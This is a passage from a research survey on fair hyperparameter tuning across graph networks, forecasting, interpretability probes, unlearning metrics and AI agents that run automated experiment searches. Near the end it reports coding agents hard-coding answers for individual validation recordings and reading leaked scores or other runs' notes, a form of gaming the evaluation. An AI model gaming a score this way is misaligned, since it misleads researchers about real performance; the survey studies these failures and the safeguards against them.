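Luo and colleagues took this further in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks* (2025), which studied tasks where each example is usually a whole graph such as a molecule. They gave GCN, GIN and GatedGCN six optional parts: edge features, normalisation, dropout, residual connections, position inputs, and the feed-forward network that transformers have in every layer. They treated each part as a hyperparameter, along with the learning rate and a depth of 3 to 20 layers, a space too large to search exhaustively. The enhanced networks took first place on eight of the 14 datasets and a top-three place on all of them.

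On ZINC, a dataset of small molecules, GCN's error fell from 0.367 to 0.076, though the best transformer was still ahead at 0.057. Two of the eight first places are practically ties, including a lead of 0.0002 on one molecular dataset where scores vary by more than 0.01 between seeds. On PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP, the enhanced GatedGCN scored 0.426 and 0.380, only 0.018 and 0.008 behind the retuned GPS.

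An enhanced GCN of this kind is a lot like a transformer that averages over neighbours instead of using global attention, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of global attention, which was the subject of the original argument. It is good evidence that global attention contributes less on these tasks than people had thought, but weaker evidence that poor tuning alone explains the earlier GCN results.

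### A baseline score from 2021

PCQM4Mv2 is a large dataset of molecules for predicting an energy gap that normally requires a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Papers on graph transformers usually compare their models with the GCN and GINE scores from a 2021 competition leaderboard. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues retuned GINE to see whether those scores were still a good baseline.

The team fixed the network at 20 layers after some preliminary experiments, then searched all 18 combinations of three learning rates, three dropout rates and two weight decay values. Each run took about eight hours on one graphics card, and the whole search took less than 200 hours. Researchers in this field report scores on the public validation split, so the team chose its settings using 10,000 molecules held out from the training data. It then averaged results over three seeds.

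| Model | Error on the validation split | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| GINE, 2021 | 0.1195 | 3.8 |
| GINE, retuned | 0.0913 | 22.7 |
| GINE, retuned, with position inputs | 0.0898 | 22.7 |
| TokenGT (transformer) | 0.0910 | 48.5 |
| GRPE (transformer) | 0.0890 | 46.2 |
| Graphormer (transformer) | 0.0864 | 48.3 |
| GPS (transformer) | 0.0858 | 19.4 |
| ET (transformer) | 0.0832 | 16.8 |

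Retuning cut GINE's error by 24%. With position inputs, GINE closed about four fifths of the gap to the best transformer. But it overtook only TokenGT in the ranking, and the two smallest transformers are still clearly ahead. Retuning also made the network six times larger and changed its activation function and type of normalisation, so "tuning" here again includes changes to the design.

### Did the baselines get more tuning than the transformers?

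These studies may repeat the original mistake in the other direction. Researchers who want to show that old networks are underrated may tune them more carefully than the transformers.

On PCQM4Mv2, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues retuned the GINE baseline but none of the transformers, and they acknowledge that more tuning might improve the transformers too. Their result shows that the old baseline was far too weak, but not that GINE is as good as a transformer.

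Unequal tuning is much less of a concern for the Long-Range Graph Benchmark. GPS went through the same search as the baselines, with slightly more configurations, and its score on the peptide datasets didn't change. The concern still applies to the newer transformers in the same tables, because Tönshoff and colleagues copied their scores from the original papers.

For node classification, Luo and colleagues used a search space that Polynormer's designers had chosen. Polynormer barely improved with retraining, which suggests that its published scores were already close to its best. Earlier comparisons had also undertuned some other transformers, and Luo and colleagues corrected at least part of that. SGFormer gained 8.7 points on one large social network, and NodeFormer gained 10.3 on Roman-Empire.

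The 2025 graph-level study is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues retrained the transformers, but none beat its published score, so they reported the published scores. This favors the transformers in one respect, because each gets the better of two results. But retraining may have failed to improve the scores either because the original teams had tuned their models well or because the retraining was too limited to find better settings. GPS gained 0.07 on PascalVOC-SP in the 2023 study, mostly from tuning and rescaled inputs that other teams hadn't used, so I wouldn't assume that every published transformer score was near its limit.

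### The lookback window in time series forecasting

A forecasting model predicts future values of a series, such as electricity use, from a stretch of past values called the *lookback window*. Many papers give every model the same window, usually 96 time steps. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, instead treated the window as a hyperparameter, with five choices from 96 to 720 steps. They tuned six model families, running 20 trials for every combination of model, dataset and forecast length. They chose hyperparameters by validation error and averaged most results over five seeds.

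Changing only the length of the input window can reverse the ranking of two models. On a weather dataset, Crossformer does much better than TimeMixer with a 96-step window, but TimeMixer does better with a 336-step window.

The length of the input window also affects a wider argument about whether a model should forecast each variable from its own past or from the past of all variables. Newer papers often reported that joint models beat PatchTST, which forecasts each variable separately, but they restricted PatchTST to a short window. Separate models tend to need longer windows. In this study, tuning selected 96 steps for them only 11% of the time, whereas it selected 96 or 192 steps for joint models in 55% of cases.

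With tuned windows, PatchTST had the best average rank on the seven standard datasets. For four model families, Abdelmalak and colleagues compared a version that treats each variable separately with one that models them jointly. The separate version won 21 of 28 comparisons, though three of the 28, all on the Traffic dataset, involve a version that ran out of memory. On six simulated physical systems whose variables strongly influence each other, such as a double pendulum, the joint versions won 18 of 24. The advantage of separate models therefore seems specific to the standard datasets, whose variables are only weakly related.

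Both sides got the same tuning here, but 20 trials are few for a search over the window, learning rate, depth, several widths and dropout. A longer search could change the closest rankings.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, evaluated eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks in their hyperparameter searches. They found that slight changes to the experimental setup or the metric undermined the usual claim that each new model improves on the last.

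An earlier preprint of the work, *Position: There Are No Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), compares five models using more than 3,500 trained networks. The team ran 40 trials per search, selected hyperparameters on validation data, and used three seeds. No model beat any other on more than eight of the 14 datasets.

The team then built a sixth model, iPatch, by combining two of the others. It had the best average rank, a result that papers often present as a new state of the art. A Friedman test on all six models gave a p-value of 0.95, so the ranks are consistent with the models being equally good. The only difference the team called significant, iPatch's 11 wins out of 14 over iTransformer, had a p-value of 0.05. Chance would produce about one such result among the 15 pairs of models.

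The preprint also describes how a rule meant to make comparisons fair hurt a baseline. A popular forecasting library set the window to 96 steps for all models, although the creators of DLinear, a simple linear model, had already reported that it underfits with windows shorter than 336. On one weather task, tuning lowered DLinear's error by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168.

The two groups disagree about when joint models help. The preprint compared PatchTST with the joint model iTransformer across the 14 datasets and found no relation between their relative performance and how similar the variables were. The simulated systems have much stronger links between variables than ordinary datasets, which may be why the pattern appeared only in those systems.

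Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* that tuning ordinary hyperparameters isn't enough, because forecasting models also differ in choices that papers treat as implementation details. One is whether a model uses the same parameters for every series or keeps some specific to each. Running existing models both ways could flip their ranking. Adding or removing extra inputs, such as the day of the week, also caused large changes. Properly configured simple feed-forward and recurrent networks matched or beat more complex designs. Performance stayed the same or improved when a simple network replaced the component meant to capture relations between series.

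### How much of a score comes from the architecture

The results from the Long-Range Graph Benchmark allow a rough split between architecture and tuning. For each dataset there are eight scores, four architectures before and after retuning. Write each score as

$$x_{as} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_s + \gamma_{as},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ is how far architecture $a$ lies from it, $\beta_s$ is the average effect of being in the original or the retuned state $s$, and $\gamma_{as}$ is whatever remains. The last term, the *interaction*, is large when some architectures gain much more from retuning than others. The variance of the eight scores then divides into three parts:

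| Dataset | Architecture | Retuning | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func | 16% | 61% | 23% |
| Peptides-struct | 18% | 61% | 21% |
| PascalVOC-SP | 79% | 20% | 2% |
| COCO-SP | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Architecture accounts for most of the variance on the image datasets but little of it on the peptide datasets, even though the models and the search were the same. The order of GPS and the message-passing networks changed only on the peptide datasets, where the interaction between architecture and tuning is large. Without that interaction, retuning would improve every architecture by the same amount and the order could not change.

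These shares depend on which models are in the table. Adding a very weak architecture would raise the architecture share everywhere, and starting from worse settings would raise the retuning share. Architecture can therefore explain more than 90% of the variance in a study's results even when the order of the two best models depends on tuning.

Removing one component at a time doesn't show how much each contributed to the total gain either. On the CLUSTER dataset, the six optional components together raised GCN's accuracy from 68.5% to 77.1%, a gain of 8.6 points. Removing only the residual connections from the finished network dropped its accuracy to 16.5%, about what random guessing among six classes would achieve. The finished network had many layers and couldn't train without residual connections, so the 60-point loss measures how much the other choices relied on them, not how much they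 added.

### When the order changed

As with test tuning, the order changed only where the trailing model gained more than the leader by a margin larger than the old lead. In the node-classification study, GCN finished ahead of Polynormer on all ten datasets where Polynormer's published lead was below three points, and on three of the eight where the lead was larger.

One recurring cause of the unequal gains was that later papers tended to copy old baseline scores instead of running the baselines again. The 2021 GINE score is the clearest example. Copying also adds errors. The 2023 reassessment lists a score of 0.396 for the transformer Exphormer on PascalVOC-SP, while the 2025 graph-level study lists 0.345.

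Another cause was a shared default that suited one kind of architecture better than the other, such as the 96-step window or the single linear layer at the end of the peptide models. Identical settings made these comparisons look careful, and a search over the usual hyperparameters would not have helped unless it included that default. In other cases, the newer architecture had parts that the older one lacked but could easily use, such as residual connections and feed-forward layers.

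The ranking stayed the same on datasets where both sides improved by similar amounts, such as COCO-SP. It also stayed the same on Roman-Empire, where GCN gained 17.6 points but had started 18.9 points behind.

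## Comparing interpretability and unlearning methods

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained model represents internally, and unlearning research tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, such as one person's private data. Both areas of AI safety research compare methods much as other fields compare architectures, by tuning each one and reporting test scores. Much of the dispute in interpretability is about whether the baselines were strong enough, and unlearning researchers disagree about which score to tune for.

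### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model turns every token of text into a long list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on those activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that converts each token's activations into a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero. Many of these features seem to match recognisable concepts, such as living rooms, so a probe that uses only a few of them might need less training data and pick up fewer accidental patterns.

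In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder probes with five baseline classifiers on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. Each probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two classes, and the autoencoders came in three sizes. The baselines, which included logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network, were trained on the raw activations, each with ten hyperparameter settings.

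They scored every probe by *AUC*, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Their test, the "quiver of arrows", treats each method as an arrow that a practitioner may or may not own. For each dataset it works like this:

1. Tune every baseline, keep the one with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
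2. Add the autoencoder probes to the toolkit, again keep the method with the highest validation AUC, and record its test AUC.
3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

If $P$ is the set of baselines, $S$ the set of autoencoder probes, and $V$ and $T$ are validation and test AUC, the result is

$$T\Big(\arg\max_{p \in P \cup S} V(p)\Big) - T\Big(\arg\max_{p \in P} V(p)\Big).$$

The change in test performance from adding autoencoder probes to the baselines is zero when the same baseline has the best validation score with or without them. It is negative when an autoencoder probe has the best validation score but does worse than the selected baseline on test data. The average change over datasets estimates how much a practitioner would gain by having autoencoder probes available.

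Picking the best autoencoder probe by test AUC would have biased the comparison in favor of autoencoder probes. The smallest test sets have 100 examples, and with balanced classes an AUC of 0.90 then has a standard error of about 0.03. If six autoencoder probes were all as good as a single baseline and their errors were independent, the best of the six would appear to beat it by about 0.04 on average. Real probes share their test examples, so the bias would be smaller, but it would still produce apparent wins across 113 datasets.

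The results were consistently negative:

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Effect of autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Quiver | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; slightly lower average test AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No meaningful gain |
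| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One autoencoder probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with altered text, such as translations | One autoencoder probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two rows don't use the quiver because their validation data don't resemble the test data. With flipped labels, for example, the probe with the highest validation AUC could be the one that best fits the wrong labels. The shifted data also exposed a weakness in the features. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC above 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on a French translation of the text.

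Some design choices favoured the autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues used average test AUC to decide which autoencoders and how many features to use, which they acknowledge is a slight leak. When several methods tied on validation data, as often happened with very few training examples, they picked the autoencoder probe. Other choices worked against the autoencoders. The team took activations from the layer where the baselines did best, and adding several autoencoder probes at once made it more likely that a bad one would be selected because of validation noise. When they compared the best autoencoder probe directly with the baseline, without the quiver, the autoencoder probe still did worse on average.

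### Why earlier results looked better

Researchers at Anthropic had previously reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes. They used one dataset and took each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team tried this pooling on a random sample of their datasets, autoencoder probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% without pooling. Then they gave the baselines a way to use all the tokens too, with a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The win rate fell to 8.7%. (These percentages fit nine, one and four wins out of 46 datasets, so they rest on small counts.)

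Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related datasets. They pooled features over tokens and converted each feature to on or off, but their baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni's team found that the on-or-off conversion made results worse. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, since the two studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines.

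Later work has mostly supported the negative result. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a new kind of autoencoder that beat older ones clearly on SAEBench, a standard autoencoder benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Ordinary linear probes reached an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, so noisy language-model datasets don't fully explain the gap.

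*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some parameters frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five features. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for things other than probing.

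### What counts as successful unlearning

An unlearning method starts from a trained model, a *forget set* of examples to remove and a *retain set* of examples to keep. The ideal result is usually the model that training without the forget set would have produced. Researchers can train that model in small experiments, but in practice unlearning is needed only when such retraining is impractical.

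Without it, there is no obvious validation score. Stronger unlearning settings, such as a higher learning rate, erase more of the forget set but also damage other abilities. Choosing a configuration therefore means deciding how much damage to accept.

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, used the retrained model to settle the matter for image classifiers. Earlier papers had tended to run competing methods at default settings. Cadet and colleagues instead gave each of 18 methods three searches of 100 trials on every combination of dataset and network. The searches minimised

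$$\tfrac13\big(|R-R^*| + |F-F^*| + |V-V^*|\big) + D,$$

where $R$, $F$ and $V$ are the accuracies on the retain, forget and validation sets, and the starred values are the retrained model's. $D$ measures how well an attacker can tell forget-set examples from unseen ones by the model's loss on them. This is called a *membership inference attack*, and $D$ is 0 if the attacker can only guess.

After this search, plain fine-tuning, which just continues training on the retain set, tied with Masked Small Gradients for first place at matching the retrained model's accuracy. Fine-tuning had previously served mostly as a baseline. Masked Small Gradients also tied for first at resisting the attacker, yet in each of the nine combinations of dataset and network, some other method matched or beat it on both measures. It came first overall because it was consistently good, which would not have counted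 in its favor under a different way of combining the results.

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, proposed a score that needs no retrained model:

$$S = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{goal}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{util}}.$$

Lower values of $S_{\text{util}}$ and $S_{\text{goal}}$ are better. $S_{\text{util}}$ is the increase in validation error caused by unlearning, or zero if there is none. If the goal is privacy, $S_{\text{goal}}$ is the gap between the model's loss on the forget set and its loss on validation examples from the same classes. If the goal is to remove the effect of biased examples, $S_{\text{goal}}$ is the negative of the error on the forget set, so more errors are better. L1-sparsity, which never uses the forget set, failed at removing bias but was a reasonable candidate for privacy.

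The weight $\lambda$ matters as much as the goal. Suppose a gentle configuration has a privacy gap of 0.30 and adds 0.01 to the error, while an aggressive one has a gap of 0.05 and adds 0.10. The aggressive one scores better only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.74. The data don't determine the right $\lambda$, and other teams weight different quantities. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), for example, tunes on a weighted score that emphasises recovering the answers an ideally unlearned model would give.

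### A score that prefers too much forgetting

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (*OpenUnlearning*, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods for language models on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They tuned each method over 20 to 27 configurations and gave each final model three scores from 0 to 1. The forgetting score is high if the model no longer reproduces the forget set. The privacy score is high if the model responds to membership inference attacks as a retrained model does. The utility score measures the abilities the model still has after unlearning.

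They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Leaving privacy out changes the order:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
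| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

GradDiff is a simple method that raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. It ranks last of the eight methods when all three scores are counted, but first when privacy is left out. It does badly on privacy because it forgets too much. A model that has never seen an author can still guess some answers, but a model unlearned with GradDiff does far worse, which lets an attacker recognise the erased examples.

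The two-part score is the wrong one if the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the data. The retrained model is such a model, yet by the same formula it would get 0.47 (last row of the table), well behind GradDiff and three other methods and slightly behind RMU and SimNPO.

Dorna and colleagues nevertheless used the two-part score to choose every method's hyperparameters, because their privacy score needs the retrained model, which a practitioner would not have. They argue that tuning on the forget set is acceptable, since the task is to erase those particular examples. But the tuning score favored GradDiff configurations that forgot heavily, and the final score penalized heavy forgetting. A GradDiff configuration that forgot less might have ranked higher, so the method's last place partly reflects the mismatch between the two scores.

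### One learning rate, two winners

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of eight earlier unlearning benchmarks for models that process both images and text ran every method with the same hyperparameters. The paper tests this practice by comparing two methods, RMU and KL Min, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each method's score is its accuracy on retained concepts minus its accuracy on forgotten ones. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL Min had almost no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. Either experiment alone would have looked like a fair comparison because both methods used the same learning rate.

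They then searched hyperparameters separately for each of nine methods, using 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. GADiff, which uses the same idea as GradDiff, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B, behind SCRUB, another older method. MANU, a newer method that had beaten GADiff on an earlier benchmark, came sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen3-VL-8B.

GADiff can lead here and still come last in *OpenUnlearning* because this score has no privacy component and rewards any amount of forgetting. On LLaVA, GADiff's accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions about forgotten concepts was 0%, whereas guessing among four options would give about 25%. Its average score was 61 points against 34 for the runner-up, and would still be about 53 if its below-chance results were replaced with 25%. The greater harm was to retained knowledge, where accuracy on multiple-choice questions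 about images fell from 72% to 48%.

The search was also narrow. Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates per method, and in 12 of 16 cases the selected one was at the end of its range, so a wider search could change the order again. With only five training images per concept, they had no separate validation set and chose configurations by training results, which may favour methods that merely suppress those five images. They measured the final scores on new images, and the gap between first and second place on LLaVA is large, so GADiff's lead there is more credible than the order of the methods behind it.

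*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports similar reversals with a retrained model as the reference. A different method came closest to that model at each of three learning rates. At the lowest rate, ranking the methods by forget-set accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking by closeness to the retrained model. With more aggressive updates, some methods overshot, so lower forget-set accuracy meant a worse match to the retrained model.

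### When validation data cannot measure the goal

Researchers can sometimes work out the ideal value of a metric without measuring it. *UnAct* (2026) removes whole classes from image classifiers. A classifier retrained without a class never predicts it, so its accuracy on that class is zero. *UnAct* therefore considers only configurations with zero accuracy on the forgotten class and chooses the one with the highest accuracy on the rest. In eight of nine cases, this rule picked the same configuration as a comparison with the retrained model, and the ninth choice was slightly worse. The selection did not use held-out data, so this result tests the rule rather than the size of the final scores. For multiple-choice questions, chance accuracy is a similar reference point, and a tuning score should not reward accuracy below it.

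Where no such value exists, the researcher needs a substitute score and some evidence that it tracks the real goal. Dorna and colleagues built 30 models that had learned the target facts and 30 that had not, then tested how well 12 common metrics distinguished the two groups. They also tested whether each metric stayed reliable after mild compression of the model or brief retraining on the forgotten data. Extraction strength, which measures how much of a memorised answer the model can complete from a partial prompt, did best overall. The membership attacks separated the two groups well but were less stable. A team with a large model can run a smaller version of this test by retraining one small model without the forget set and checking whether the configurations with the best tuning scores come close to that model.

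If the validation data are misleading, as with Kantamneni's flipped labels, it is better to fix one configuration per method beforehand, using cleaner data, than to select on the misleading data. If the goal involves a trade-off, the researcher should choose how to weight the objectives before the search, then repeat the selection with several other weightings. This requires no new training if the scores of every configuration were saved. A method that wins only for a narrow range of weightings is a good choice only for someone who wants that balance.

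## When AI agents run the search

In the searches described so far, a person or a random-number generator chose the configurations. Increasingly an AI agent does it instead: a language model that writes and runs code, working unattended for hours or days. One common arrangement goes by the name *autoresearch*, after an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, describe how it works. The agent gets a dataset, a scoring script that it may not edit and one file of code that it may. It then repeats three steps:

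1. Change one thing in the code, such as the learning rate or the number of layers.
2. Train the model and read its score.
3. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise restore the previous version.

Karpathy started an agent on a language-model training script of about 630 lines and reported that it found better architectures and better hyperparameters over hundreds of experiments. (Because one loop changes both, it is hard to say afterwards how much of the gain came from each.)

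### Why later rounds are not independent trials

Random search chooses each configuration without looking at earlier validation scores. An agent's fiftieth proposal depends on the first 49 scores, so the validation data influence which configurations are tried as well as which one is selected.

Combining candidates based on their validation scores can overstate accuracy more than picking the best one. In an artificial example, a researcher scores 100 programs that answer at random on 1,000 yes-or-no validation examples. Each program has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will score about 54%. The researcher then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100. The vote's expected accuracy is about 60% on the validation examples but still 50% on new ones.

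The earlier upper bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, allows only 4.8 points of optimism for 101 candidates, but the vote's validation score is ten points too high. The bound fails because it holds only if the candidates are fixed before anyone sees the validation scores, and the researcher used those scores to build the last candidate.

An agent that keeps any change that scores better does a milder version of this. Part of each accepted change's gain may come from luck on the validation examples, and the next round builds on that change, so these lucky gains can accumulate.

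In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed how to bound the damage, in work that began the field of *adaptive data analysis*. The idea is to count the models that the search could possibly have ended on, whatever the validation data had turned out to be. If there are $M$ of them and $n$ validation examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of the $M$ models satisfies

$$|\text{validation error} - \text{true error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

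*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* gives this form for errors between 0 and 1. If the configurations are listed in advance, $M$ is the length of the list. In an adaptive search, the final model depends on the replies the agent received, so $M$ is the number of different sequences of replies it could have received. More detailed replies allow more possible sequences, which weakens the guarantee.

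For 50 rounds, 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the guarantees are:

| Search | Possible outcomes ($M$) | Largest gap allowed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 configurations listed in advance | 50 | 2.8 |
| Agent learns only whether each model beat the best so far | $2^{49}$ | 6.1 |
| Agent learns the exact accuracy each time | $5001^{50}$ | 21 |

These are worst cases, and a real search usually does far better. But they explain why the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's 2015 rule of announcing only new best scores, works. Most submissions don't set a new best, so most replies are the same and far fewer sequences of replies are possible. In the second row of the table, if the researcher also decides beforehand to stop after seven improvements, only the positions of those seven matter. That leaves about 14 million possible sequences at the seventh improvement, and the gap allowed falls to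 4.7 points.

### When the agent can see the answers

The theory treats the validation set as something that the agent sees only through scores. Some loops show it much more.

Askarbekuly and colleagues ran their loop on a real product task, identifying which verses of the Quran appear in a speech-recognition transcript and splitting the transcript by verse. They had 258 recordings and no separate test set. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each had three runs of at most 30 experiments or one hour. The score was a sum of error rates, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0. Claude's three solutions averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007.

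All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. The Codex solutions also contained hard-coded answers for individual recordings, with between 19 and 41 verse numbers in the code, while Claude's solutions contained none.

In a second study, the researchers added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. The memorising stopped, and Codex's tenfold lead shrank. On the held-out recordings, the combined error for finding and splitting verses was 0.085 for Codex and 0.121 for Claude, so Codex's general algorithm was also better on average. The researchers changed four things at once, so it isn't clear which of them stopped the memorising.

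The search in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had a different weakness, a tiny validation set. The project measures the speed of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Running a full benchmark takes a lot of compute, so the researchers asked a coding agent for a way to choose 32 of 107 tasks and predict a model's score on all 107 from those 32. The agent had the results of six models. To validate a method, the researchers fitted it on five models and predicted the sixth, holding out each model once, and gave the agent only the average error. They tested the result on a seventh model, which the agent never saw.

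The validation score covered two quantities for each of six models, so an agent free to rewrite the prediction method had only twelve numbers to fit. Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which was not part of the score, went from 3.90 to 4.00. A change of 0.1 on one model is too small to interpret, but the search had plainly not improved predictions for new models.

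### The selection gap on Kaggle-style tasks

Most agent searches have more data than that. The usual test bed is MLE-bench, which turns past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents and places each result on the original human leaderboard. The *medal rate* is the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal.

An agent typically produces many candidate solutions and has to choose one to submit. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), Toledo and colleagues (2025) found that choosing by test score instead of validation score would raise medal rates by 9 to 13 points. This is the selection gap, and a rule that doesn't use test scores could not recover all of it, because the best test score is also partly luck.

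Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the gap for several ways of organising the search. Each used the same language model, with one graphics card and 24 hours per task. They report the results as percentiles of the human leaderboard.

On 29 tasks, the selection gap was largest (6.8 points) for *best-of-N*, which runs independent sessions of up to six hours each and submits the solution with the highest validation score. It was smallest (1.9 points) for a single session that used the whole 24 hours. The four search strategies built from shorter sessions differed from one another by at most 2.7 points, so a 6.8-point selection gap is big enough to change which of them looks best.

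The adaptive theory alone would predict the opposite order, since the best-of-N sessions never see each other's scores and the single session reuses its own throughout. The likely reason is that each session writes its own validation procedure. One may hold out an easy 10% of the data and another a hard 20%, or a bug may inflate one session's score, and best-of-N then compares the scores as if they measured the same thing. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the single session does well because it keeps the same validation code across attempts.

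They also tried adding more agents to the long session, on 14 of the tasks:

| Setup | Chosen by validation score | Best by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| One session that delegates to helper agents | 63.6 | 67.4 | 3.8 |
| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

Three parallel sessions found better solutions than one, but much of the advantage disappeared when the agents had to pick a solution without seeing the test scores. The confidence intervals are about ±4 points, so only the last row is clearly different.

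A noisy validation score can still be worth using. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent build simple models for 36 prediction tasks from scientific journals, with five independent attempts at each. They scored each attempt from 0, for a trivial predictor, to 1, for the published deep-learning model. Across the 153 attempts with a reported validation score, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was only 0.40, and the validation score exceeded the test score in 102.

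Even so, choosing the attempt with the best validation score gave an average test result of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the median attempt and 0.93 for the attempt with the best test result. So selecting on validation achieved about four fifths of the possible gain over the median attempt. Attempts at the same task usually had similar results, with a median range of 0.10, and choosing the second-best attempt does little harm when results are that close.

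### Fixed splits and hidden labels

Earlier work on MLE-bench had found that agents got worse if they searched for long enough, and explained this as overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected the scoring procedure instead. Their agent, AIRA2, runs eight workers in parallel, each with its own graphics card, and develops a shared population of solutions. Before the search starts, the system splits the labelled data once:

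- 80% for training, which the agents can see
- 10% for scoring candidates during the search, with the labels hidden
- 10% for choosing the final submission, which plays no part in the search

The agents never score themselves. A separate program runs each solution and returns only the score.

They compared this with the older arrangement, where agents pick their own splits and report their own scores, on 30 tasks with three runs each:

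| Average percentile | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed splits, hidden labels, separate final set | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |

(The paper's text gives somewhat smaller gains, of 13.0 and 18.4 points.) The agents kept improving for three days under the new rules but gained nothing after the first day under the old ones. The new rules gave better results even though the agents could not train on 20% of the labelled data and never retrained the final model on the full labelled set.

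The experiment replaced the whole procedure at once, but the effect of the final selection step can be judged separately. If the search had overfitted its scoring data, choosing the final submission on the untouched 10% should have helped a good deal. It made only a marginal difference, and test results improved steadily even when the team chose by the search score. This suggests that inconsistent scoring, rather than memorised data, caused the earlier decline. In the team's extreme example, a bug in an agent's own scoring code can produce a perfect validation score that no later solution can beat. The remaining gap to the best test score was about four points.

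The separate final set may matter more in longer searches, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still appear with more compute. The final set also provides an easy check, because a large drop from the search score to the final-set score shows that something has gone wrong.

Hiding the labels takes some care. In the Quran study, agents read the work of parallel runs through a shared code repository and left notes for "future runs" in their persistent memory. In two of the longer runs by Ellington and colleagues, the agent found the published score in the task's documentation and used it to estimate its own test score.

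The same precautions apply if a researcher has an agent tune two architectures for a comparison. If the agent writes separate validation code for each, it may select their hyperparameters by different standards. The researcher can prevent this by fixing the split and the scoring program before the agent starts tuning.

### The argument that agents overfit little

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* goes further and argues that ordinary agent searches hardly overfit because successful strategies are easy to describe, the same reason Arora and Zhang gave for human researchers.

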